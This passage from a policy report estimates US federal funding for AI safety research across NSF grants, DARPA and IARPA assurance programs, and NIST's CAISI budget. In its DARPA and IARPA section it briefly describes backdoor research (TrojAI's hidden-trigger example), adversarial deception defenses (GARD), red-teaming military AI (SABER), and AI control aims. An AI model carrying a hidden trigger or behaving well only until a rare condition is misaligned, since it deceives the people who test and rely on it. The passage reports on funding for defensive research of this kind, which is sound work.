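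The effect on the margins of error depends on how much the grants vary in size. If the standard deviation of their sizes equals the average size, a fairly mild assumption, the variance of the estimate doubles. The five-year estimate for robustness then becomes 6 percent plus or minus 3.8 points, or about $18 million to $78 million a year on the $800 million base (calculated here). Even the low end is more than twice the federal contribution to SLES, although it covers a much wider category of research.

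### Judgment calls and fashionable words

A bigger sample would narrow those margins but would not reduce sorting mistakes, which matter most for rare categories. If 6 percent of AI grants truly concern robustness, and a reader recognizes all of them but also wrongly puts 3 percent of the other AI grants in the category, the estimate rises to 8.8 percent (calculated here). The increase is large because the small error rate applies to a much larger group.

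Researchers normally check whether a classification depends on who did it by having two people sort the same items independently and reporting how often they agree. *Trust Issues* reports no such check and warns that its results rely heavily on individual judgment. It did limit disagreement by asking which of several concrete research directions a grant belonged to, rather than whether the grant was "trustworthy", a word on which readers would differ. Grants with several aims are still hard to classify. *Trust Issues* would put a new method that both improves a benchmark score and is easier to interpret under capabilities first and interpretability second, but another reader could reasonably reverse the order. With 60 AI grants in a year, moving one average grant changes a category's share by 1.7 percentage points (calculated here), which is nearly the entire share for interpretability. Because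 the sorted sample is public, a second reader could redo all 500 grants, which would take about 42 hours at five minutes each (calculated here).

Relying on abstracts also introduces error. NSF publishes an abstract for each award but not the full application, so this method misses any safety aim that appears only in the application. It probably also finds safety aims in some grants that don't have them, since applicants have reason to use words that funders like. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, cite earlier research that found a link between promotional language in funding applications and success.

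Political change can shift this vocabulary quickly. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that 34 percent of successful NSF grants used terms related to diversity, equity and inclusion in 2022 and 9 percent did in 2025. Some of the drop reflects changes in what NSF funds and some must reflect changes in how applicants describe similar work, but a keyword count cannot separate the two. The Federation of American Scientists avoided one version of this problem in its fairness category by counting only work on how models behave and ignoring the many abstracts that promised to involve researchers from underrepresented groups.

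Trustworthiness has also been fashionable. NSF listed "the frontiers of trustworthy AI" as a main aim in its budget request for 2024, and an applicant who noticed could easily have added a sentence about reliability. One sentence should not change a project's primary direction, so such additions are less likely to have inflated the 10 to 15 percent estimate than the 18 percent estimate, which includes secondary and tertiary aims.

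The study suggests that NSF could ask every AI applicant to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and could tell reviewers to favor projects that do. This might well produce more research on trustworthy AI. But it would also encourage every applicant to claim some connection, which would make the study harder to repeat because the projects that are really about trustworthy AI would be harder to identify.

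Language models may now be changing the abstracts too. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large universities as well as all public NSF and NIH awards, and found that the use of language models had increased. If applicants with different projects use the same few models to polish their text, the wording of an abstract could become a less reliable guide to the project's purpose. It is not yet known whether this has happened to safety grants.

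### Automated counts of AI grants

Hand-sorting is practical for 500 abstracts but not for every federal AI grant. Several groups have automated the first step, finding the AI grants, but so far their categories have been too broad to show how much of the money goes to safety.

Schoeberl and Dohmen used Dimensions, a commercial research database whose software assigns each grant to a field. They counted 19,459 of 235,692 competitive grants from 45 federal agencies as AI grants because the software had placed them in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". This let them compare agencies on the same terms. They found that the Navy made about 2,300 AI grants, second only to NSF, and that AI accounted for 28 percent of the Navy's grants, compared with 13 percent of NSF's.

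The field label is too coarse to identify safety research. A project that tests whether a language model deceives its users and one that sharpens satellite images could both be labeled AI. Schoeberl and Dohmen recognize this limit and call for research into which topics within AI each agency funds. They also checked the software's labels by reading 200 randomly chosen grants and found them reliable enough for their purpose. But AI grants were about 8 percent of the total, so such a sample would contain only about 17 of them (calculated here), too few to establish how well the software recognizes AI.

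The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, used a method that others can inspect, described in *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*. Its team started with two existing lists of AI terms and used word2vec, a language-processing tool that gives similar lists of numbers to words used in similar ways. The team searched AI journals for words close to those on the lists, dropped the ambiguous ones, and repeated the search in the funding agencies' own databases. It then classified a project as AI if at least one "core" term appeared, such as "machine learning", or at least two ambiguous terms, such as "neural network", which can also refer to a brain.

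The OECD used this method to measure AI funding at 13 agencies and funding programs, including NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Dascoli (2021), citing these results in *Fact of the Week*, reports that AI funding at NSF and NIH grew from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, when AI made up 14.5 percent of NSF's funding.

The OECD team then sorted the AI projects by subject using topic modeling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and a person decides what each group is about. This produced 21 topics under five themes: general techniques, fields such as computer vision, medical uses, other uses, and AI's prerequisites and impact. Safety is not among the themes. The method favors subjects with many projects and a distinctive vocabulary, and safety research has neither. A paper on making a vision model robust, for example, is largely written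 in ordinary computer vision terms.

Someone could instead write a list of safety terms and apply the OECD's two-group rule. "Adversarial example" might serve as a core term, but most of the words safety researchers use have other meanings. "Alignment" is also a routine step in comparing DNA sequences, "robust" is a common term in statistics, and "safety" could refer to a laboratory's chemicals. Whoever wrote the list would need to test it against hand-sorted grants, which the sample from *Trust Issues* could provide for CISE.

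The automated studies also differ in their estimates of how much AI research there is. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that AI's share of federal grant money stayed at around 8 percent from 2017 through 2022. In Stanford HAI's data, AI-related grants rose from about $0.7 billion in 2020 to $3.4 billion in 2022 (calculated here from cumulative totals). A grant can involve AI without AI being its main field, and researchers in many fields were adopting AI during those years. If robustness received a constant 6 percent of AI funding, its funding would be flat on the first measure and would grow nearly fivefold on the second.

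### Sorting with language models

Language models can classify abstracts more by meaning than a keyword search can, and recent studies have used them on very large numbers of grants. Nananukul and Kejriwal classified 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025. They first used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to identify the projects that developed or used AI in a substantial way, which came to 9,363, or 15.9 percent. The model then filled in a fixed form for each of these, recording what the AI did, the disease area and the kind of data used.

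The 15.9 percent is about eight times the 2 percent that Schoeberl and Dohmen found at NIH for 2017 to 2023. Growth explains some of the difference, but the two counts also used different criteria. The newer count, made with a language model, treats a cancer study that uses machine learning to predict drug response as an AI project, even though its main field is probably oncology.

The form had no entry for safety, so the study does not show how much of the research concerned safety. The first attempt put 41.5 percent of projects under "Other" for disease area. The researchers revised the rules by hand and cut this to 17.7 percent, finding groups of projects on subjects such as chronic pain and alcohol use disorder that the first categories had hidden. A safety count would need similar revision, and the written rules that Silva and Oduro used to separate safety from ethics and reliability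 in conference papers would be a sensible starting point.

*NSF-Scify* (Rao, You and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract claims about the world and proposals for research from each abstract in an NSF database of 412,155 awards from 1970 to 2024. When asked for claims alone, the model often labeled plans as claims, and asking for both together reduced this problem. The paper did not sort grants by safety, but separating claims from proposals would be very useful for doing so, because many abstracts begin by explaining why reliable AI matters and then propose research on something else. A classifier that considered only the proposals would be less likely to count these grants as safety research.

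Rare categories are hard for both automated classifiers and human readers. If 60 of 1,000 AI grants concern safety, a model that classifies 95 percent of both safety and other grants correctly will find 57 of the 60 and wrongly add 47 of the other 940, for a total of 104. The estimated share is then 10.4 percent instead of 6, and almost half the grants on the list do not belong there (calculated here). Researchers who know the error rates can recover the correct 6 percent by subtracting the 5 percent false-positive rate from 10.4 percent and dividing by 0.9, which is the sum of the two accuracy rates minus 1. But to learn the error rates, they need many grants that people have already sorted by hand.

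*One Bad NOFO?* (2025) instead examined 40,514 notices of funding opportunities that federal agencies published between 2009 and 2024, and found AI grants that spending records fail to capture. Such notices could reveal general programs that invite safety research, including at agencies that publish poor abstracts. But they describe what an agency hoped to fund, so they would help someone find safety grants without showing how much money went to them.

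*Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on scientists' assessments of how their own work related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and applied to the OECD's funding database. A survey asking AI researchers how their work relates to safety could supply the same kind of training data.

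NSF already has labels that come fairly close to AI safety. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy* lists the agency's own uses of AI, including a tool that sorts CISE proposals into budget areas. "Artificial Intelligence" and "Trustworthy AI" are separate areas, and a proposal can belong to both. NSF trained the tool on tagged proposals from earlier years, and in December 2025 it still listed the tool as under development. The tool gives each proposal a probability for each area, and someone chooses the cutoff. A lower cutoff would produce a larger total for trustworthy AI from the same proposals.

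The existing tags may be more useful than the tool. *Trust Issues* estimated NSF's funding for trustworthy AI from a sample because NSF had offered no overview of it by then. If the tags cover most funded CISE proposals, NSF could add up the corresponding awards and publish a figure with no sampling error. To estimate funding for safety in the narrow sense, someone would still have to sort the tagged grants again, but there would be far fewer to read.

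## Adding DARPA and IARPA assurance programs

Even classifying NSF's grants perfectly would miss the research that defense and intelligence agencies fund by contract. The omission is probably large. In fiscal year 2019, DARPA had up to $36 million for just two programs, one on explaining AI systems and one on verifying them (calculated here from a budget document discussed below), while the robustness share in *Trust Issues* implies $30 million to $48 million a year for all of NSF.

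Funding for DARPA and IARPA assurance programs is harder to add to an estimate than funding for another NSF program. Defense budget lines combine assurance research with unrelated projects, intelligence budgets are mostly secret, and people disagree about whether research that makes a military system dependable is AI safety research.

### Seven candidate programs

| Program | Agency, first year | Aim | Best documented budget |
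|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | DARPA, 2016 | Models whose decisions users can understand | At most $36.4 million in FY2019, together with Assured Autonomy |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA, 2017 | Evidence that autonomous systems with learned parts are safe | See XAI |
| GARD | DARPA, 2019 | Defenses against deceptive inputs | One team's four-year, "multimillion-dollar" award |
| SABER | DARPA, 2025 | Attacking battlefield AI to find its weaknesses | – |
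| CLARA | DARPA, 2026 | Machine learning combined with reasoning that people can check | – |
| TrojAI | IARPA, 2019 | Finding hidden triggers in trained models | – |
| BENGAL | IARPA, 2023 | Finding and reducing faults in language models | – |

A dash means the table gives no figure, though the agency may have published one. DARPA's budget books normally give a sum for each unclassified program, so someone could probably use them to fill in most of the DARPA rows.

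XAI is the oldest of the seven. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented it to prospective bidders in August 2016. He planned research on explainable models, the interfaces that show explanations to users, and the psychology of what makes an explanation work. According to *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, a forum post from the time, teams would test their methods on two problems: picking out events of interest from mixed media, and choosing actions for an autonomous vehicle or robot in simulated missions.

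In DARPA slides from 2020, Scherlis lists three technical approaches. Researchers can train a model to use features that people recognize, give the model a more structured and causal form, or leave an opaque model unchanged and fit a simpler, explainable one to its behavior. All three are interpretability research. XAI's work on interfaces and psychology is further from safety in the narrow sense, so a strict count might include only part of the program.

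Assured Autonomy closely resembles NSF's SLES program. DARPA's plans for 2020 included mathematical proofs that a learning system keeps certain safety properties, and monitors that detect when the environment no longer matches the training data. Teams would also develop "assurance cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, which software could re-evaluate during operation. The University of Pennsylvania's SLES robot, which detects situations outside its training, would fit well in Assured Autonomy. Anyone who counts all of SLES as safety research therefore has little reason to exclude Assured Autonomy, apart from its military sponsor.

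GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) deals with inputs altered to fool a model. When DARPA (2019) announced the program, it explained that existing defenses protected only against specific attacks known in advance. GARD was meant to produce broader defenses. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's testing office, adds the theoretical goal of identifying what makes a system vulnerable and which properties make it robust. Intel was the prime contractor for one team, with Georgia Tech as its partner.

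DARPA's announcement calls such deception an "acute safety challenge", but GARD would have been ineligible for SLES, which excluded security research. A count that includes both programs therefore uses two definitions of safety research.

SABER and CLARA are more recent. SABER supports a "red team" that attacks the military's deployed AI systems to expose their weaknesses. CLARA aims to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that engineers can have high confidence in the whole system.

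IARPA's TrojAI concerns sabotage during training. An attacker might train a road-sign classifier to read every sign correctly except those with a yellow sticker, which it reports as speed limits. Ordinary tests would probably never reveal this because they would not include the sticker. TrojAI researchers tried to detect such triggers in finished models, and NIST built test models and ran the evaluations. The research may also be relevant to people who use the narrow definition, whose worries include models that behave well until some rare condition occurs, whether or not anyone planted the behavior.

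BENGAL covers faults in large language models, such as bias, invented facts and leaks of sensitive information. Of the seven programs, it focuses most clearly on these models, which now dominate discussions of advanced AI. However, a strict count of AI safety funding would exclude work on several of the faults.

### Finding a program in the defense budget

*Department of Defense FY 2025 Request* (2024), from the computing researchers' group CRA, lists three main categories of defense research funding: basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3). The Army, Navy and Air Force each have their own accounts, and DARPA is part of a separate "Defense Wide" account.

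Within each category, DARPA's budget books divide funding into program elements. Each program element is divided into projects, and each project contains individual programs such as XAI. A "program element" is therefore much bigger than a program, despite its name.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows how much an estimate depends on the budget level used. It covers the program element for information and communications technology, which contained both XAI and Assured Autonomy.

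| Level, in $ millions | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program element: Information and Communications Technology | 379.6 | 405.0 | 442.6 |
| Project: AI and Human-Machine Symbiosis | 69.2 | 96.9 | 161.2 |
| XAI and Assured Autonomy together, at most | 33.1 | 36.4 | 51.6 |

The bottom row is this report's calculation of the project's total minus both the funding for its other known programs and the $25 million Congress added in 2019. It is an upper limit because the remainder could include further programs. Exact figures from the two programs' budget lines would be better.

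Counting the whole program element for 2019 would give at least eleven times the amount for the two assurance programs (calculated here). About 63 percent of the element was for cybersecurity (calculated here), including research on restarting the power grid after a cyberattack. Another part paid for radios that share the airwaves more efficiently.

Counting only the AI project is better but still includes much work unrelated to safety. In 2018, the project included $19.2 million for translating languages with few available linguists and $16.9 million for software that produces competing interpretations of events from conflicting reports. Its budget grew by $27.7 million the next year, but Congress added $25 million of that, which DARPA planned to spend on recognizing patterns in sequences of events and applying AI to chemistry data.

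Searching the program descriptions for safety terms doesn't reliably identify AI safety research. One cybersecurity program was developing "safe and reliable autonomous software agents", but their job was to break into networks of hijacked computers and disable the malware there. Another program, Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, planned to study the assessment of "trustworthiness", but its plans refer to interviewing and vetting people, though they also mention the robustness of AI systems as one challenge. DARPA requested $24.1 million for this program in 2020, so including it would raise the ceiling for XAI and Assured Autonomy by almost half (calculated here).

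One program in the exhibit moved to another program element in 2019, and another had a companion effort under basic research, so following a program over several years means checking several parts of the budget. The 2020 figures are also only requests. DARPA's planned 2020 funding for the whole element rose from $376.9 million in one president's budget to $442.6 million in the next.

The series breaks in fiscal year 2026, for which HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a summary by a company that tracks government contracts, shows a $0.0 million request for this program element. This probably reflects a reorganization rather than the end of the research, because DARPA regrouped other budget lines in the same year. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists two projects in the new structure that had no funding under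 those names in 2024 or 2025. A chart based on the old line would show a drop to zero even if the research was still funded.

The request for DAT-06, one of the two new projects, is $974.0 million, nearly twice the $494 million that NSF planned for core AI in 2025. According to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, the project funds classified programs that public budget books do not describe. Most of the money may have nothing to do with AI, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of it pays for assurance.

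The available evidence on IARPA's funding consists mainly of individual contracts, which can be difficult to find. Researchers in TrojAI have acknowledged IARPA's support under Army contract numbers, so a search of spending records for IARPA could miss their work, while a search for the Army would count it as Army research. Adding up the contracts that contractors have announced would give a minimum for a program's funding, but the gap between that minimum and the true total would be unknown.

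### How CSET's totals changed with the counting rule

*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a CSET study, is the most thorough public attempt to count military AI research, and it shows how much such counts depend on these choices. The study examined the 2020 research budget books of DARPA and the military services, which contained 143 program elements, 674 projects and 2,312 smaller units it calls components, mostly individual programs or lines of research.

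The researchers searched the descriptions at every level for two lists of keywords. The AI list includes "machine learning", "computer vision" and "neural network". The autonomy list includes "unmanned" and "robot", but also words as general as "algorithm" and "predictive". They classified 287 components as related to AI and 789 as related to autonomy, with 198 in both groups.

They then added up the money in three ways. The first total includes only the relevant components. The second includes the full cost of every program element whose own description matched the keywords. The third, which they call the maximum, is the second plus relevant projects and components from elsewhere in the budget. The results for DARPA in fiscal years 2018 to 2020 were as follows.

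| What the total includes | AI | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant components | $1.6 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Whole program elements | $3.1 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Maximum | $4.2 billion | $8.4 billion |

The AI total varies by a factor of 2.6 even though the agency, years, keywords and documents are the same. If 5 percent of DARPA's AI money went to safety research, the estimate would be about $26 million a year under the first rule, $52 million under the second and $70 million under the third (calculated here). Also counting all autonomy research as AI would give a still larger figure.

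Unlike the hand sort of NSF grants in *Trust Issues*, this study covered the complete budget books and had no sampling error. The range of its estimates comes from disagreement about what to include, so a larger or more careful search would not have narrowed it.

Counting whole program elements can include work unrelated to AI. The Air Force's University Research Initiatives, with an estimated cost of $1.15 billion over seven years, qualified as AI because its description mentions AI alongside priorities such as nanotechnology and sensor networks, but none of its six components had an AI keyword in its description. DARPA's main program element for basic research also qualified, although only 19 of its 50 components were related to AI. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* describes the same element as covering electronics, mathematics, materials and computing.

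The second rule can also undercount funding. The Navy's AI total fell from $2.5 billion for relevant components to $1.4 billion for whole program elements, because much of its AI research sat inside elements with other main purposes. DARPA's total almost doubled under the same change. For all the services and DARPA together, the two rules give almost the same total, about $5.9 billion (calculated here), but this doesn't show that the method is reliable, because large errors in opposite directions canceled out.

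The first rule is the best starting point for a safety estimate because it comes closest to individual programs. Its total is probably somewhat too low because some projects do not divide their costs among components. But Konaev and colleagues warn that program managers may have mentioned AI in their descriptions because it was fashionable, even where it was a minor part of the work. They advise treating the amounts more as a sign of priorities than as exact figures.

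The study gives no dollar total for safety research. It relied on reading program descriptions because there seemed to be no straightforward way to search by keyword without missing many relevant programs or including unrelated ones. It concluded that DARPA led in research on safe and secure AI, but that most military AI programs did not mention safety or security. Only 11 of the 287 AI components used the word "trust". The descriptions are short public summaries, as the study acknowledges, so a program could do substantial work on reliability without mentioning it there.

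The boundary is hard to draw even in their list of DARPA's safety and security programs. The list includes GARD, XAI and Assured Autonomy, but also Learning with Less Labels, which aimed to reduce the amount of labeled data that models need, Transparent Computing, a program for detecting intruders in computer systems, and Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, the program that planned to help vet people. The list is useful for finding candidates, but adding up the budgets of all its programs would not give an estimate of safety spending under any of the definitions in use.

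### The $2 billion AI Next campaign

In September 2018, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion over several years. Work on robustness was only part of the campaign, so the total is a poor measure of defense spending on trustworthy AI.

DARPA described five kinds of work. Two, making AI more robust and protecting machine learning against adversaries, were directly about assurance. A third, next-generation AI, included explainable systems but also common-sense reasoning. The other two were more efficient AI and automating important Defense Department tasks. Highnam (2018), in slides on DARPA's AI strategy, gives faster security clearances and brain control of prosthetic limbs as example applications. The slides show Assured Autonomy and XAI alongside processors modeled on the brain, autonomous surveillance and hunting for intruders on computer networks.

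The announcement gave one sum for the whole campaign. If DARPA had spent the $2 billion evenly over five years, the campaign would have cost $400 million a year. XAI and Assured Autonomy could have accounted for at most 9 percent of that in 2019 (both figures calculated here). Including GARD and other programs would raise the share, but the increase can't be calculated from the headline figure.

Adding the whole campaign to the $7.5 million a year of federal money for SLES would give a total of about $408 million, 98 percent of it from DARPA (calculated here). Nearly all of the apparent safety spending would then depend on counting translation tools, efficient processors and automated paperwork as safety research. Dividing the campaign's money equally among its five kinds of work would not give a reliable safety figure either, because DARPA never said they cost the same.

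Including AI Next in a total also risks double counting. The campaign included existing programs as well as new ones, so adding XAI or GARD separately may count the same money twice. Adding AI Next to the official government-wide AI budget carries the same risk, because that budget has its own line for DARPA. The campaign is more useful for finding relevant programs than as an amount to add.

### AI Forge

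AI Forge is the newest candidate and in some ways the strongest. It began with the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for a technology development program led by DARPA in collaboration with NSF and CAISI. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's guide for researchers, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies met at a January 2026 workshop to agree on research challenges.

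The partners published the resulting list of 15 challenges on 1 June 2026. The three research areas are AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's launch announcement, includes among the stated aims preparing for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". For a defense program, that is unusually close to the narrow definition of AI safety. Neither the older DARPA programs nor the required parts of NSF's call for SLES state this aim as explicitly.

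DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. DARPA expects to make several awards a year. If "several" means three to eight, the program would cost about $2 million to $24 million a year at these award sizes (calculated here). This range is too wide to be much use in a total, but it suggests a program similar in size to SLES and far smaller than AI Next.

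Later terms for the first cycle are narrower. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the website of the program's research forum, gives a budget cap of $1.5 million, apparently for each project, including labor and overhead. Five projects at that cap would cost $7.5 million (calculated here). Applicants must leave computing costs out of their main estimate and list their computing needs separately. The award sizes will understate the federal cost if the government pays for that computing. If AI companies donate it, total support for the research will exceed federal spending, as it did when Open Philanthropy supported SLES.

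As of early December 2026, no announced award or overall budget is known for DARPA's *AI Forge* program. Its program page reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information but gives no dollar amount. In August 2026, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. An estimate for fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, should therefore not include the possible value of future awards. DARPA may have committed money to the nonprofit that runs the forum, but that would be a payment for a program that had not yet announced any research.

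The program's structure will make later counts difficult too. The nonprofit, Riverside Research, will sign subcontracts with the universities, so a search of direct federal awards may show a large contract with Riverside Research instead of separate awards with project descriptions. The forum's website also lists 13 government sponsors, including IARPA and several military services, but doesn't list how much each contributes. Someone who adds up agencies' budgets could easily count a project under both DARPA and NSF, or count CAISI's contribution again as part of NIST's budget.

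The AI Forge forum expects projects to release their results under permissive open-source licenses, and plans to publish a record of what they produce. If it does, outsiders will be able to judge the relevance of the research from its results as well as from a short budget description.

### Should military assurance research count?

The first argument against counting Assured Autonomy is its military purpose. DARPA wanted the program's methods tested on "platforms of interest to the DoD", which means military vehicles and other defense systems. A proof that an unmanned submarine stays within its operating limits may be valuable to the Navy without showing how to control a much more capable general-purpose AI. Much of the spending on such a project may also go into adapting a method to one particular machine.

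A more serious objection is that assurance can increase the use of risky systems. Konaev and colleagues worry about neglect of safety partly because it could delay the fielding of military AI, and they want commanders to have enough justified trust in these systems to use them. Someone worried about handing too many decisions to machines could reasonably think the same research makes that more likely. NSF's announcement of AI Forge gives this concern some support. NSF assistant director Erwin Gianchandani says in the announcement that the program will advance "AI capabilities" for national security, and both agencies hope it will speed up adoption.

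This objection is weaker than it seems, however. Safety research on commercial AI can also make companies more willing to release their systems, and estimates of safety funding do not normally exclude it for that reason. Unjustified trust is also dangerous. Konaev and colleagues cite investigations of the Patriot missile system, which killed friendly forces in 2003 partly because its operators relied on the automation too uncritically. Research that shows operators when not to trust a system could prevent such deaths. It would still not belong in a count limited to advanced AI, but because of the type of system rather than the military sponsor.

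The main argument for counting these programs is that people outside the military could also use their results. XAI was meant to produce a software library that others could develop for defense or commercial use. DARPA (2021) publicly released GARD's testbed, data and tools so that researchers anywhere could evaluate defenses against attacks on machine learning. A university using them to test a medical image classifier would benefit from the spending as much as a defense contractor.

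DARPA opened XAI more than six years before NSF opened SLES, and GARD four years before. Leaving out these programs would make it look as if the federal government funded almost no interpretability or robustness work in those years beyond ordinary NSF grants. That would be a serious error in a history of the field, even if little of the early work applies directly to today's language models.

Some people in the AI safety field now welcome defense involvement for a different reason. The post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* calls the program's work crucial for getting alignment research into government and military systems. On this view, working with the military is part of the benefit, because armed forces may be among the most dangerous users to lose control of an AI system. The argument is plausible, but it is a better reason to fund AI Forge than to count every older assurance program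 as safety research.

Public release of results is a better test for deciding which programs to count than the name of the agency. There is a good case for including GARD's open tools and XAI's general methods in a broad count of robustness and interpretability research, but a weak case for including work that adapts a known method to one weapon. The Defense Department's budget categories offer a rough way to separate the two. Konaev and colleagues found GARD under basic research, and XAI and Assured Autonomy under applied research, while field testing of military equipment usually falls under advanced technology development. The categories are imperfect, since an applied project can produce a general method, but they are already in the budget and do not depend on anyone's opinion of the military.

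A narrow count must also exclude general robustness research that doesn't concern advanced AI. AI Forge would probably qualify based on its stated aims, once it makes awards. Parts of TrojAI and BENGAL might also qualify, but their budgets are the hardest to find. The best documented figure for the older programs is the combined ceiling for XAI and Assured Autonomy, but most of that money paid for research on systems the narrow definition isn't meant to cover.

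## Counting the budget of NIST's AI Safety Institute

DARPA's assurance work is hard to find in the budget, but there is little doubt that it is research. Congress has specified up to $10 million a year for NIST's AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but the institute mainly tests AI models and writes guidance, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is research. Including all of NIST's other AI work raises the figure for fiscal year 2026 to at least $55 million.

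### The sums for each year

Published figures for the institute come from different stages of the budget, and some of them cover much more than the institute.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | House bill | $15 million | AI standards and risk framework at NIST |
| 2024 | Final law | Up to $10 million | Establishing the institute |
| 2025 | Request | $47.7 million more | AI research, standards and testing at NIST |
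| 2025 | Final law | 2024 arrangement extended | Same as 2024 |
| 2026 | Senate committee | $6 million | CAISI, on top of NIST's existing AI research |
| 2026 | Final law | At least $55 million | AI research and measurement at NIST |
| 2026 | Final law | Up to $10 million | CAISI, probably as part of the $55 million |
| 2027 | Request | $28.0 million | CAISI |

The $15 million for 2024 appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY24 Appropriations Bills*. It was for NIST's standards work in general, so the final $10 million was not a one-third cut to the institute's budget. Senate Democrats called the $10 million a "down payment" in *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. The amount was worded as "up to" $10 million, so NIST could have spent less on the institute.

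For 2025, NIST asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI, according to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025). In March 2025, Congress instead extended the 2024 arrangement to the end of the fiscal year. NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million in both years (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*), so NIST could have found the extra money only by cutting other research. The extension most likely meant that the institute could again receive up to $10 million.

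The $6 million figure is a recommendation from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44*, which accompanied the committee's bill for 2026. The final agreement replaced that recommendation. The committee also recommended keeping NIST's "AI-research base activities" at their 2024 level, so it recommended more than $6 million in total for AI work.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the final agreement, which Congress approved in January 2026. The agreement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. Both sums are in the explanatory statement that accompanies the law and may not appear in the law itself. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the act gives the statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement by House and Senate negotiators.

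NIST's own figure for CAISI's budget is $11.0 million before the increase requested for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026). That is $1 million above the ceiling, and they do not explain the difference. NIST may have added money from elsewhere in its laboratory budget. The same presentation listed the agency's 2026 spending plan as still under review, so CAISI may finally receive a different amount for the year.

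### The unsettled budget for 2027

The president's request would raise CAISI's budget by $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share of the laboratory budget would rise from 1.3 percent to 3.8 percent (calculated here).

Congress had not decided on the $28 million request by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to its announcement, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill would give NIST's laboratories about $725 million, nearly the same as the amount requested for them, but CAISI's share cannot be determined from that total. The Senate committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), is dated 12 November. Agencies are running on stopgap funding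 that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate bill that would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how much the center needed. Over six years, the two versions would authorize $120 million and $600 million (calculated here), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money in either case. The president requested $8 million more for 2027 than the committee's bill would authorize.

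### What the $55 million covers

The $55 million has caused more confusion than any other figure for NIST. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) describes all of it as CAISI's allocation. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026), published the same day by the same grant-advice company, assigns $10 million to CAISI and $45 million to other AI research. Almeida's split is better, but the article lists the AI Safety Institute's work under the $45 million, even though the institute and CAISI are the same body. MacKenzie's *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* says that NIST gets "up to" $55 million for AI, but that amount is a minimum.

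It is less clear whether CAISI's $10 million is part of the $55 million or additional to it. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members treat it as part of the $55 million. They were writing to leaders of the committee that had negotiated the agreement, so a misreading seems unlikely. If they are right, at least $45 million goes to AI work that CAISI does not have to do. If the $10 million is additional, NIST's AI total could reach $65 million or more (both totals are calculated here).

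In its report, the Senate committee supported some of this wider work, including evaluations of models for accuracy, robustness and interpretability. It also wanted a database of AI-generated content, a prize competition for detecting such content, and research on fraud and scams. The report gives no separate dollar figure for any of these. A count of trustworthy AI research could include nearly all of them, but a narrow safety count would leave out the work on fraud and AI-generated content. It might include some of the robustness and interpretability work, depending on which systems NIST tests.

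NIST's overall budget is an even worse guide. MacKenzie reports that it rose from $1.16 billion in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026 and calls this a major increase. By this report's calculation, about 96 percent of the rise was for outside and construction projects that members of Congress selected. Funding for NIST's own laboratories, which pays for its AI research, fell by $13.3 million.

### The comparison with other countries

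In September 2024, when the institute was still new, the Center for AI Policy claimed that the United States was spending less than its peers. The group compared the budgets that governments had announced for their AI safety institutes and found that the United States had announced less than the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. It took the totals from a European think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, and converted them into dollars. The ranking left out France and Japan, which had institutes but had not announced budgets.

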